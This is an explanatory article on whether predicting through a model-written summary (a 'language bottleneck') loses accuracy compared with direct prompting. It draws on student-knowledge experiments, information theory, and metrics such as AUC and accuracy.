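# Do predictions made through a written summary stay as accurate as direct prompting of a language model?

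## What does it mean to predict through a written summary?

A language model can make predictions about a person or a case from a record of the past, such as the questions a student got right, the reviews a customer wrote, or the course of a patient's illness. The simplest method is direct prompting, which gives the model the full raw record and a question. With a language bottleneck, one model writes a summary of the record, and a model that sees the summary but not the record makes the prediction. People can read and edit the summary, but the predictions may be less accurate because a short text cannot hold everything in a long record.

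In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) simulated 2,000 students who answer arithmetic questions such as 3 + 8 or 6 ÷ 5 (rounded to a whole number). Student 1585 has mastered all four operations but always rounds divisions down, forgets to carry in addition, fails with negative numbers, and fails any multiplication that involves 7. A model receives 50 of this student's questions, each marked as answered right or wrong, and must predict whether the student will get a new one right, such as 7 × 8.

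Call the record X, the new question q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Direct prompting puts all 50 lines and the new question into a single prompt. The bottleneck has two steps. An encoder, the model that reads the raw record, writes a summary S. Its instructions ask for a concise text with whatever a reader would need to predict the answer to any new question, and in the arithmetic runs the text could have at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). A decoder then receives S and the question, and answers yes or no. In symbols:

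- direct prompting: p(y | q, X)
- language bottleneck: p(y | q, S), where S = f(X) and f is the encoder

The decoder receives only the summary of X, so it cannot recover anything the encoder left out. For student 1585, GPT-5 wrote that multiplication was generally solid but that the student had missed 5 × 7. GPT-4o wrote that the student consistently gets multiplication right. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, listed 5 × 7 among the correct answers. GPT-4o's text gives a decoder no reason to predict that the student will struggle with 7 × 8. A model with the raw record could use the missed 5 × 7, though it might not.

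The encoder f writes S without the question q, and the same S is used for every question about that student. Berthon and van der Schaar call this kind of shared summary a "global student model". In per-question reasoning, by contrast, the model returns to X for each question. The distinction matters for accuracy because an encoder given the question could write the answer into S, while one writing a shared summary has to predict which details will be useful.

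Researchers have used the same two-step design for other kinds of data. *TimeSRL* (2026) summarises behavioural records, then predicts mental health from the summary alone. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), one model writes a caption for an image, and a text classifier assigns the label using only that caption. *TimeSRL* trains its summary writer by rewarding summaries that lead to correct predictions, whereas the caption classifier has no influence on the captions.

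### Explanations, chains of thought and concept lists

A bottleneck resembles several other ways of getting readable text out of a model, and the differences decide what the text can do.

The most familiar written summary is the explanation a model gives of its own answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that these explanations are highly plausible (convincing to people) but questionably faithful (accurate about the process behind the decision). In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked other models to predict how a model would answer a slightly altered case, with and without its explanation of the original one. Across 18 models, the explanations improved predictions by 11 to 37% of the amount still possible. But 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For example,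 GPT-5.2 declined to swerve in a traffic dilemma, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the pedestrians' sexes were swapped. Some explanations in the study were written before the answer and others after it, but in both cases the model had access to the case itself, so its answer did not have to depend on the explanation.

An explanation becomes a bottleneck when a model has to predict from it without seeing the original input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an early example, compares a model that explains a label it has already chosen with a pair of models in which one writes an explanation for two sentences and the other predicts the label from that explanation alone. The dataset suited the experiment because readers can easily tell which label an explanation supports, so the text partly reveals the answer. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses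 a similar design for images. In both designs, the text is written to justify one label for one input. Summarizing student 1585 is harder because the summary has to be useful for questions nobody has asked yet. Whether a text explains a prediction just because the prediction was made from it is a separate question.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to elicit this "series of intermediate reasoning steps" from large models. Because the raw input stays in the prompt, the model can bypass its written steps, as Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer from the written steps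 alone, and used a similar method to train another that could still read the question when it answered.

| Test | Steps alone | Steps and question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Arithmetic | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 55.5% | 68.7% |

The average loss is under four points, but the loss on MMLU is 13 points, and two of the tests show small gains. The writer of those steps also knew the question, so the result applies to a bottleneck written for each question and doesn't settle how well a summary shared across questions would do. The two techniques can be combined. An encoder may reason at length before it writes the summary, and the design is still a bottleneck as long as only the summary reaches the decoder.

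The word "bottleneck" comes from an older line of work. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used a network g to turn a knee x-ray into scores for ten features radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second network f turned those scores into a grade of arthritis, so the prediction was f(g(x)). A radiologist who disagreed about the bone spur could overwrite that score and see the grade change. The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck model had a slightly lower root mean square error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On photographs of 200 bird species, it got 19.9% wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, and the versions that did not adjust their concepts to the final task got about 24% wrong.

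Concept lists have known drawbacks. Somebody has to label the concepts in the training data, and *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that these labels are harder to obtain than labels for the final prediction. The model can also get information past the list in ways its users do not intend, a problem called leakage. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, Antonio De Santis of the Polytechnic University of Milan described a newer method that draws the concepts from what a model has already learned, puts them into plain language and allows at most five per prediction. It beat other concept bottlenecks, but he said that uninterpretable models still outperform it.

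A language bottleneck replaces the fixed list with a text. A list with one score per arithmetic operation has no place to record that student 1585 fails multiplications involving 7, which takes half a line in a text. However, a text has no fixed slots to check one by one, so there is no blank entry to show that a fault has been left out.

### Why anyone accepts a possible loss

The main purpose of predicting through a written summary is often something other than accuracy. In recommendation, systems write a profile of a customer's tastes and use it to choose products. *SteerEval* (2026) names the main intended benefit of this as transparency and scrutability for users, meaning that they can inspect and correct what the system has inferred about them. A teacher can do the same with a summary of a student, and can add things the record lacks.

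Berthon and van der Schaar tested such an addition. They deleted every question on one of the four operations from the students' records, had GPT-4o summarize the rest, and then added one sentence to each summary on how well the student had mastered the missing operation. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.1%, which shows that the decoder uses what a teacher writes. A teacher could also add the same sentence to a direct prompt, but the experiment did not test that, so it does not show an advantage over direct prompting.

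Editing a written profile doesn't always steer predictions as intended. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) rebuilt a system that predicts ratings from written profiles. They replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery thrillers and scored 330 titles from three genres. Predicted ratings rose by 0.07 on average, but the increase for crime titles was not statistically detectably larger than for the others. They attribute this to the predictor being trained to estimate ratings rather than rank items, and not to the written profile itself.

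A written summary can also be reused. A teacher can keep it on file, a colleague can read it, and a different model can act as decoder. But the method doesn't necessarily save time. With four test questions per student, Berthon and van der Schaar found that writing a summary and predicting from it took roughly twice as long as direct prompting, because it requires running two models.

### Accuracy, AUC and mean absolute error

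Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right after a cut-off converts each probability to yes or no. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, and it needs no cut-off. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and true scores, so lower is better.

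These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose two models estimate the probability that a student will answer each of ten questions correctly, and model B's probabilities are exactly half of model A's.

| Question | True outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3 | right | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 4 | right | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.66 | 0.33 |
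| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 8 | right | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Six answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Both models rank 21 of these pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 21/24, or 0.875. The three exceptions are questions 5 and 6, 5 and 8, and 7 and 8. With a cut-off at 0.5, model A is mistaken only on questions 5 and 8, so its accuracy is 80%. Model B's predictions are all below 0.5, so it predicts "wrong" for all ten answers and its accuracy is 40%. With right answers counted as 1 and wrong answers as 0, the MAE is 0.31 for A and about 0.46 for B.

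Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with a cancer model. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, no patient would qualify for advanced surgery, but the AUC would stay the same. So when accuracy drops through a bottleneck, the summary may have lost information that separates the cases, or the decoder may be assigning lower probabilities to all of them, which a different cut-off would fix.

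Accuracy also depends on how common each outcome is. The clinical guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns that a model that predicts the majority outcome for every patient can be highly accurate but have no clinical value. In XES3G5M, a dataset of mathematics answers that Berthon and van der Schaar also used, students got 85% of questions right. A program that always predicts a correct answer would have an accuracy of about 85% and an AUC of 0.5.

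### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The accuracy gap is the score of direct prompting minus the score of the summary bottleneck. A positive gap means the summary made predictions worse if the metric is accuracy or AUC, but better if it is MAE, where lower scores are better. Mamie and van den Bergh measured an MAE of 0.763 from raw reviews and 0.784 from written profiles, a gap of −0.021, so the profiles did slightly worse.

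Comparing the two routes shows the effect of the summary only if nothing else differs between them. Both must use the same underlying model, since comparing a strong encoder with a weak direct predictor would mostly measure the difference between the two models. They must also use the same test questions and the same record X. Berthon and van der Schaar met these conditions in their main comparison. One model served as encoder, decoder and direct predictor, each route predicted four questions per student, and no model reasoned in writing before it answered.

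Prompting effort is harder to equalise, because predicting through a summary involves tuning two prompts instead of one. Herrewijnen and colleagues review evidence that changing a prompt's spacing or punctuation can alter a model's prediction, and that asking for an explanation, or even adding the words "Please answer this question", can lower performance. If each method is tested with only one wording, a gap of a point or two between them could come from the wording.

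Berthon and van der Schaar also fine-tuned a decoder on 1,600 labelled examples from one dataset and 3,200 from another, which raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. To measure how much accuracy is lost by using summaries in that setting, one would have to train a direct predictor on the same examples, with the raw records instead of the summaries.

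## Must a summary lose accuracy, and how could it gain any?

A perfect predictor is at least as accurate with a record X as with a summary S of it, and may be more accurate. Given X, it can run the encoder to obtain S and then predict exactly as the best reader of S would.

The formal version of this is the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(X; Y) between a record and an outcome is the average number of bits by which the record reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose a yes/no outcome is a coin toss without the record (1 bit of uncertainty) and 90% certain with it (0.47 bits). The record then carries 0.53 bits about the outcome. The encoder sees only X, so the variables form a chain, Y → X → S, in which the summary depends on the outcome only through the record. For any such chain,

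I(S; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The same holds for each question separately, whether or not the encoder has seen the question. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result for accuracy with two classes. The best possible classifier, which knows the true probabilities and picks the more likely class, is no more accurate on processed data than on raw data.

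The inequality applies only when everything in the summary comes from the record, so it doesn't rule out gains from outside facts, such as the gain from the sentence Berthon and van der Schaar added about a missing operation.

A summary S is sufficient if it supports the same probabilities as the record X for every question q: p(y | q, S) = p(y | q, X). An ideal predictor then gets the same accuracy and AUC from either. A summary can also match the record's accuracy without being sufficient. Suppose the record implies a 95% chance of a right answer on one question and 55% on another, while the summary supports only 75% for both. The yes/no predictions are the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the summary no longer ranks the first question above the second, so AUC can fall.

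A short summary can be enough when a few hidden facts produce many outcomes. In the arithmetic simulation, a list of skills and faults generates all of a student's answers. When Berthon and van der Schaar gave GPT-4o that list as the summary, it predicted the answers with 98% accuracy. The list came from the simulator, so it could include information that 50 answers would not reveal. Still, the result shows that a few lines can hold nearly everything needed to predict the answers, and that a strong decoder loses little accuracy when it works from them. Writing those lines from the answers is harder, and ordinary summaries often missed the student's misconceptions.

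### Information loss and reading gain

A language model that reads a long record isn't an ideal predictor, so the inequality does not bind it. Let A*(X) and A*(S) be the best accuracies possible from the record and from the summary, and let e(X) and e(S) be how far a real model falls short of each. Its actual accuracy is A* − e, which gives

accuracy gap = [A*(X) − A*(S)] − [e(X) − e(S)]

The first bracket is the information loss, which is never negative. The second is the reading gain, which is positive when the model makes better use of the summary than of the record. Predictions from the summary are more accurate than predictions from the record if the reading gain is larger than the information loss.

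Take a student for whom 80% of questions are ordinary and 20% turn on a misconception that the summary omits. These numbers are invented:

| | Ordinary questions | Misconception questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor, history | 95% | 90% | 94% |
| Ideal predictor, summary | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Real model, history | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Real model, summary | 93% | 38% | 82% |

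Even an ideal reader of the summary does worse than a coin toss on the misconception questions, because it can't identify them and so predicts that the student will do as well on them as on the rest. The information loss is 94 − 84 = 10 points. The long history distracts the real model, which scores 18 points below the ideal reader when both use the history but only 2 points below when both use the summary. The reading gain is therefore 18 − 2 = 16 points, and the accuracy gap is 10 − 16 = −6 points, in favor of the summary.

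Within that average, direct prompting is 13 points less accurate than the summary on ordinary questions and 22 points more accurate on those about the misconception. If these rates stayed fixed, direct prompting would be more accurate overall once misconception questions made up more than about 37% of the test. It would also be more accurate if the model got better at reading histories. With a shortfall of 5 points instead of 18, its accuracy from the history would be 89%, 7 points above the summary's. A summary that matches or beats direct prompting may therefore still have lost a lot of information, and the result may not hold for a stronger model.

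Nobody knows the ideal accuracies for real students and patients, so an experiment can measure the total gap but not how much of it comes from information loss and how much from reading. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, avoid this problem with an artificial task. A model reads a log of permissions that someone granted, withdrew or reinstated, and has to decide whether a service may now write to a database. The current state of the permissions determines the answer, and a program can compute that state exactly by replaying the log. The state is a sufficient summary, meaning it loses no information needed for the answer, so any gap comes from reading.

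The reading gain was large. Qwen2.5-14B's AUC fell from 0.85 after 8 events to 0.53, close to guessing, after 256 when it read the log, but stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 when it read the state. When Guo and Guo gave the model both, its results moved back toward those from the log alone, so at least part of the benefit came from removing the log.

However, a program wrote that summary. When Qwen2.5-14B had to keep its own account of the permissions and rewrite it every 16 events, its predictions were at chance after 256 events. Its final accounts used only 171 of the 256 tokens allowed, but it had dropped permissions that it treated as inactive, and only 8 of the 80 final accounts mentioned the one in question. This loss of information cancelled the gain from reading a summary.

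Stronger models had less to gain from reading the state instead of the log. With the 256-event log, gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, was right 95% of the time, four percentage points less than with the state. At 1,024 events, it was more accurate with the state by 12 points in one run and 9 in another.

### Why long records are hard to read

Researchers disagree about how much input length itself affects performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information, and even when a mask kept them from attending to the extra text.

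Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length itself lowers accuracy in retrieval. Liu hid one statement, such as a river's secret code, in other text and varied that text. With neutral filler, four of five small models kept an accuracy of 97% to 100%, and the longest test ran to 32,000 tokens. Statements in the same format as the hidden one cut accuracy to between 11% and 21% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the same river a different code. Masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it, so Liu argues that masking itself reduces accuracy. The retrieval task was synthetic, the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

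The dispute matters for records like student 1585's. The record has only fifty answers, but they share one format and some of them conflict, since the student gets most multiplications right but misses those with a 7. If competition between similar lines is the main problem, a summary that resolves the conflicts could help even when the record is short.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* proposes another remedy, which is to have the model recite the relevant evidence before it solves the problem. This is a form of chain of thought, so direct prompting might capture some of the benefit of reading a short summary without losing the information a summary leaves out.

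### Usable information

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for limited readers. Let V, the predictive family, be the set of predictors that a reader is able to use. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can reach

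I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true outcome y after seeing x, and ∅ means that f sees no input. I_V is called predictive V-information. Suppose that without any input, the best predictor in V gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, so H_V(Y | ∅) is 1 bit. If the best predictor in V always gives the true outcome a probability of 0.6 from the record and 0.8 from the summary, the record has 0.26 bits of V-information and the summary has 0.68.

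A summary can have more V-information than the record it was written from, but only if V excludes some functions. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, which summarizing can't increase. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it, so decrypting the message raises the V-information from near zero. Similarly, an encoder that turns 50 scattered answers into "fails any multiplication that involves 7" helps a decoder that would not have found the pattern itself.

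Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that it is not a violation, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since the inequality concerns mutual information and V-information is a different quantity.

The definition of V-information requires every predictor in V to have a counterpart that ignores the input and still makes the same prediction, which guarantees that V-information is never negative. This requirement fits prompted models badly because a fixed model with a fixed prompt may be unable to ignore a distracting record. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that, even within the theory, the V-information of a single example is negative when the model would have done better without the input.

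Limited training data can have the same effect as limited computing power. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that learns the average position of two groups from N examples of each, in d dimensions, and assigns a new case to the nearer average. For large d its error rate is roughly

Q(√r / √(1 + (d/2r + 1)/N + d/(4rN²)))

where r measures how well separated the groups are and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. They then compress the data to k dimensions in a way that preserves the whole distance between the groups, which replaces d with k in the formula. With r = 4 and 10 examples per group, the error is about 30% in 1,000 dimensions and about 10% in 100. An ideal classifier would err 2.3% of the time in either case, so the compression loses nothing useful and the improvement is all reading gain. It shrinks as N grows, because the classifier approaches the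 ideal on the raw data too.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can create information for a learner with limited resources. They point to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of its games alone. These results show that a gain is possible, but they don't predict that a particular written summary will help. The size of the gain depends on the encoder and the decoder.

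### How much do written summaries keep?

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimated the mutual information between documents and their summaries. Their encoders, which they call compressors, were small models, and their decoders, or predictors, were usually larger. For each summary s of a document x, the estimate compares how likely a model finds s given x with how likely it finds s given each of the N documents in the sample:

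I(X; S) ≈ average of [log p(s | x) − log(mean of p(s | x′) over all N documents x′)]

A summary vague enough to fit any document scores close to zero. The estimate can't exceed log N, where N is the number of documents, which is about 4.3 bits for the 20 documents sampled from each question-answering dataset. A summary reaches that limit if it makes clear which document it came from. A line with little more than a patient's name could come close, but it would be useless for almost any medical question. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) points out that a common class of estimators has a similar limit, the logarithm of the batch size.

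Within that range, larger compressors did better. Summaries from Qwen2.5-7B carried 5.5 times as much information per token as those from the 1.5B version and led to 1.6 times the accuracy. On clinical records, predictions from summaries written by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o's predictions from the uncompressed text by 4 points. On financial reports, they reached 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy. The compressor also mattered more than the predictor. On the clinical records, going from a 1B to a 7B compressor raised accuracy by 60%, while going from a 70B to a 405B predictor raised it by 12%.

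In these question-answering tests, the compressor received the question and was told to keep only what was needed to answer it, without giving the answer. The results therefore provide little evidence about shared summaries.

Compressors made mistakes even when they were shown the question. In 36.3% of these errors the summary contained a wrong answer, in 33.3% it contained no answer, and in 30.4% it left out a necessary detail. A wrong statement may do more harm than an omission, because the decoder may answer as if it were true instead of discounting it for the encoder's error rate, as an ideal reader would.

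A summary can also preserve information about the record that doesn't help predict the outcome. *SUMONE* (2026) masks parts of a history and tests whether a model can reconstruct them from the summary. This test favors summaries that keep more details, whether or not those details are useful for any prediction.

*PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) came closer to measuring predictive value. An expert teacher summarized 100 programming students, each from four successive versions of their code. A language model then estimated how strongly each summary pointed to that student's code rather than code by others. The expert's summary scored higher than a generic one in 88% of comparisons on the code it described, but in only 73.5% on code the student wrote later. A generic summary is easy to beat, and Woodrow and Piech call the study a proof of concept. The results also depended heavily on the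 estimator. One based on the token probabilities of an 8B model scored the generic summary higher in most comparisons.

### Summary length

Information theorists describe the effect of length on accuracy as a rate-distortion trade-off, where the rate is the size of the compressed version and the distortion is the error from using it. Raising the length limit never increases the lowest achievable distortion, because every shorter text is still allowed, but an actual encoder may do worse with a higher limit.

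Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) computed the best possible trade-off between length and accuracy for short artificial prompts made of zeros and ones in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*. Most existing compression methods fell far short of it. Only their own method, which saw the question and could vary the length of its output, beat the best possible compressor that doesn't see the question. So when a summary of a given length loses accuracy, the cause may be a poor choice of what to include rather than the length limit.

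Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, give a lower bound on the error of any predictor that works from a summary of B bits:

P(error) ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log |𝒴|

H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, |𝒴| is the number of possible answers, and the bound applies when B is less than the information the question requires. For a yes/no outcome, H(Y | Q) is at most 1 bit, so the right-hand side is never above zero and the bound is uninformative. This is as expected, because an encoder that knows the question can answer it in one bit.

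A summary shared across many questions must be longer than one written for a single question. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate the extra length at roughly H(Q), the uncertainty about which question will come, which is 6.6 bits for 100 equally likely questions. This is too low if the answers are unrelated, because a summary of B bits can then carry on average at most B/100 bits about each answer, so certainty about all of them takes 100 bits. The summary can be much shorter when a few skills and faults explain most answers, as with the simulated students.

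With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 128-token text can in principle encode about 2,100 bits, but readable prose uses only a small part of that, so the theoretical limit is rarely the obstacle. In Guo and Guo's experiments, each component of the state took about twenty tokens to write out. At that rate, a 128-token summary has room for about six facts. Student 1585's summary needs five: one for the mastery of all four operations and one for each of the four faults. They fit if the encoder picks out those five and doesn't use its tokens on individual answers.

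*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) measures this trade-off in real summaries. It takes N questions about a document, counts the number k that the summary helps to answer, and defines the distortion as N − k. Repeating the count at several lengths gives a curve for each summarizer. The steepness of the curve should depend on whether the summarizer knows the question. For Berthon and van der Schaar's shared summaries, the gap to direct prompting narrowed as the token limit rose. In the study by He et al., the summarizers knew the question, and accuracy hardly changed whether they were asked for three, six or nine sentences.

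## What did the experiments on student knowledge find?

Berthon and van der Schaar compared predictions made through a written summary with direct prompting, using simulated students and records from two real mathematics platforms. GPT-4o and GPT-5, the strongest models in the comparison, were between zero and five percentage points less accurate when predicting through a summary. Smaller models ranged from more than six points less accurate to 16 points more accurate. Some results changed between the paper's first version, published in June 2025, and its revision in February 2026.

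### The students and their records

Each simulated student has mastered some of the four arithmetic operations and may also have misconceptions from a list of six, such as forgetting to carry or failing whenever a number is above 10. A student always gets a mastered operation right unless a misconception applies, and always gets an unmastered one wrong. A predictor that knew a student's skills and misconceptions could therefore be right every time.

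Real students guess, slip, learn and forget. A summary written once describes a single state of knowledge, so Berthon and van der Schaar kept only sessions short enough for that state to stay roughly constant. They took sessions from Eedi, a British platform for school mathematics. Each had at least 40 answers, with at most three minutes between answers and at least five seconds per answer to exclude random clicking. This left 623 sessions. For XES3G5M, whose questions were originally in Chinese, they allowed gaps of up to ten minutes and accepted runs of 34 answers, which gave 1,245 sessions from 996 students.

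The filter probably helps the summary. The raw record lists a student's answers in order, so a model given that record could detect improvement that a summary may leave out. But students improve little within one session. The results therefore apply to a quiz or a tutoring session, and the summary might lose more over a school year.

| | Simulated | Eedi | XES3G5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the record | 50 | 30 | 30 |
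| Questions to predict | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test students | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Longest summary allowed | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 512 tokens |

The length limit is much tighter for the simulated students, at about 2.6 tokens per observed answer compared with 17 for the real students. An encoder can name most of the topics in a real student's Eedi record, but it can't list a simulated student's 50 arithmetic questions in 128 tokens.

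### Accuracy with and without the summary

The first version compared six models. The gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the summary did better. Because of rounding, some gaps are 0.1 larger or smaller than the difference between the scores beside them.

| Model | Simulated: direct | Summary | Gap | Eedi: direct | Summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.5% | 62.7% | −10.2 | 34.7% | 37.2% | −2.5 |
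| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5% | 64.6% | 0.9 | 64.7% | 58.3% | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.0% | 79.1% | −0.1 | 58.0% | 62.5% | −4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.5% | 79.4% | −0.9 | 67.0% | 65.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.5% | 78.2% | 1.3 | 65.5% | 64.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 82.5% | 1.5 | 70.3% | 68.2% | 2.0 |

Berthon and van der Schaar concluded that the accuracy of predictions made through a written summary stays within 2% of direct prompting. That holds for eleven of the twelve comparisons, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6.5 points on Eedi. The Eedi figures come from single runs with 400 predictions each, so GPT-4o's two-point loss there amounts to eight fewer correct predictions.

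The revision added GPT-5 and averaged three runs for each language-model result. It gives these accuracies for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 12B:

| Model | Simulated: direct | Summary | Eedi: direct | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 87% | 71% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 80% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% | 79% | 58% | 62% |

On the English translation of XES3G5M, GPT-5 scored 81% from the record and 76% from the summary.

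Berthon and van der Schaar describe the loss as typically within two points, which seems to understate it for the two strongest models. Their losses exceeded two points in three of five comparisons. GPT-5 lost three points on Eedi and five on XES3G5M, and GPT-4o lost five on the simulated students. GPT-5 lost nothing on the simulated students, even with the 128-token limit.

On the simulated students, Gemma 3 12B scored 79% through the summary in both versions, but its direct score fell from 79% to 63%. Its apparent 16-point gain from the summary therefore comes entirely from the lower direct score. With 800 predictions per run, a 16-point change is far too large to be chance, so something about the direct runs must have differed. One possibility is a stronger tendency to answer "No". For the open models, the prediction is whichever of the tokens "Yes" and "No" gets the higher score, so a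 small shift in those token scores can flip many predictions without any change in how well the model reads the record.

The scores should also be compared with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Eedi, tested direct prompting on 1,600 students from an online learning platform. Those students got 66.5% of their questions right, so always predicting a right answer would score 66.5%, and always predicting a wrong one 33.5%. If the rate in the filtered Eedi sessions is similar, GPT-4o's 66% on both routes in the revision is no better than always answering "Yes", and the two routes could match even if neither captures much about the individual student. Qwen2.5-3B's 34.7% and 37.2% are close to the score for always answering "No", so its small gain from the summary is hard to interpret.

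The simulated students give a clearer comparison because they follow known rules and the models' scores span a wider range, but they are less like real students.

### Where the accuracy is lost

A bottleneck can fail when the encoder writes the summary or when the decoder reads it. The simulation can separate these failures because the correct summary is known. GPT-4o was 98% accurate when given the true list of skills and misconceptions, so the decoder accounts for at most two points of the shortfall. With its own summaries, GPT-4o scored 82.5% in the first version and 80% in the revision, so most of the shortfall comes from the summaries.

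Direct prompting also falls well short of 98%, with an accuracy of 84% to 85%. Both methods require GPT-4o to infer a student's rules from 50 answers, which is difficult for GPT-4o whether or not it writes the result down. In the first version, predictions from GPT-4o's summaries are roughly 16 points less accurate than predictions from the true list, but only 1.5 points less accurate than direct prompting.

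Misconceptions account for most of the difficulty. In a separate run with 20 test questions per student, Berthon and van der Schaar grouped the students by how many misconceptions they had. The untrained GPT-4o baseline was right 98% of the time for students with none, 89% with one, 81% with two and 77% with three or more. The last group included 135 of the 197 students, so the average mostly reflects the students who were hardest to predict.

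The same pattern appeared when three models summarized a student from 100 answers. All three correctly described which operations the student had mastered. Only OpenAI's o1 identified any of the student's four misconceptions, and it found the trouble with negative numbers.

That one is the easiest to find because it affects so many questions. Subtractions use numbers from 0 to 15, and almost half of the possible pairs give a negative result. If the four operations are equally common, this is about 12% of all questions, or six in a record of 50. Multiplications use numbers from 1 to 10, and 19 of the 100 possible pairs include a 7. These make up about 5% of all questions, so a record of 50 would contain two or three on average, and about one record in eleven would contain none.

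GPT-5's summary of student 1585 shows the difference. It cites nine wrong subtractions, all with negative results, but only one wrong multiplication, 5 × 7, and it lists 4 × 5 and 6 × 5 as correct. Since the student can multiply by 5, a reader who knew how the simulator works could conclude that the student has trouble multiplying by 7. GPT-5 recorded the evidence but did not draw that conclusion. Neither the encoder's instructions nor those for direct prompting describe the kinds of misconception to look for, so a model has to find the pattern unaided in both cases.

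Because of these frequencies, a poor summary can still score about 80%. If the encoder describes the operations correctly but misses the student's problem with 7, a misconception that a teacher would want to know about, the decoder's accuracy for that student drops by at most about 5 percentage points.

Berthon and van der Schaar then paired GPT-4o with weaker models, using GPT-4o once as the encoder and once as the decoder. The last column, from their main comparison, shows results with the weaker model in both roles.

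| Weaker model | GPT-4o writes, weaker model predicts | Weaker model writes, GPT-4o predicts | Weaker model does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.1% | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.5% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5% | 66.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.5% | 64.9% | 62.7% |

Every pair did better with GPT-4o as the encoder. Berthon and van der Schaar report an advantage of 5 to 10 points, which fits three of the pairs, but the advantage for Gemma 3 12B was only two points.

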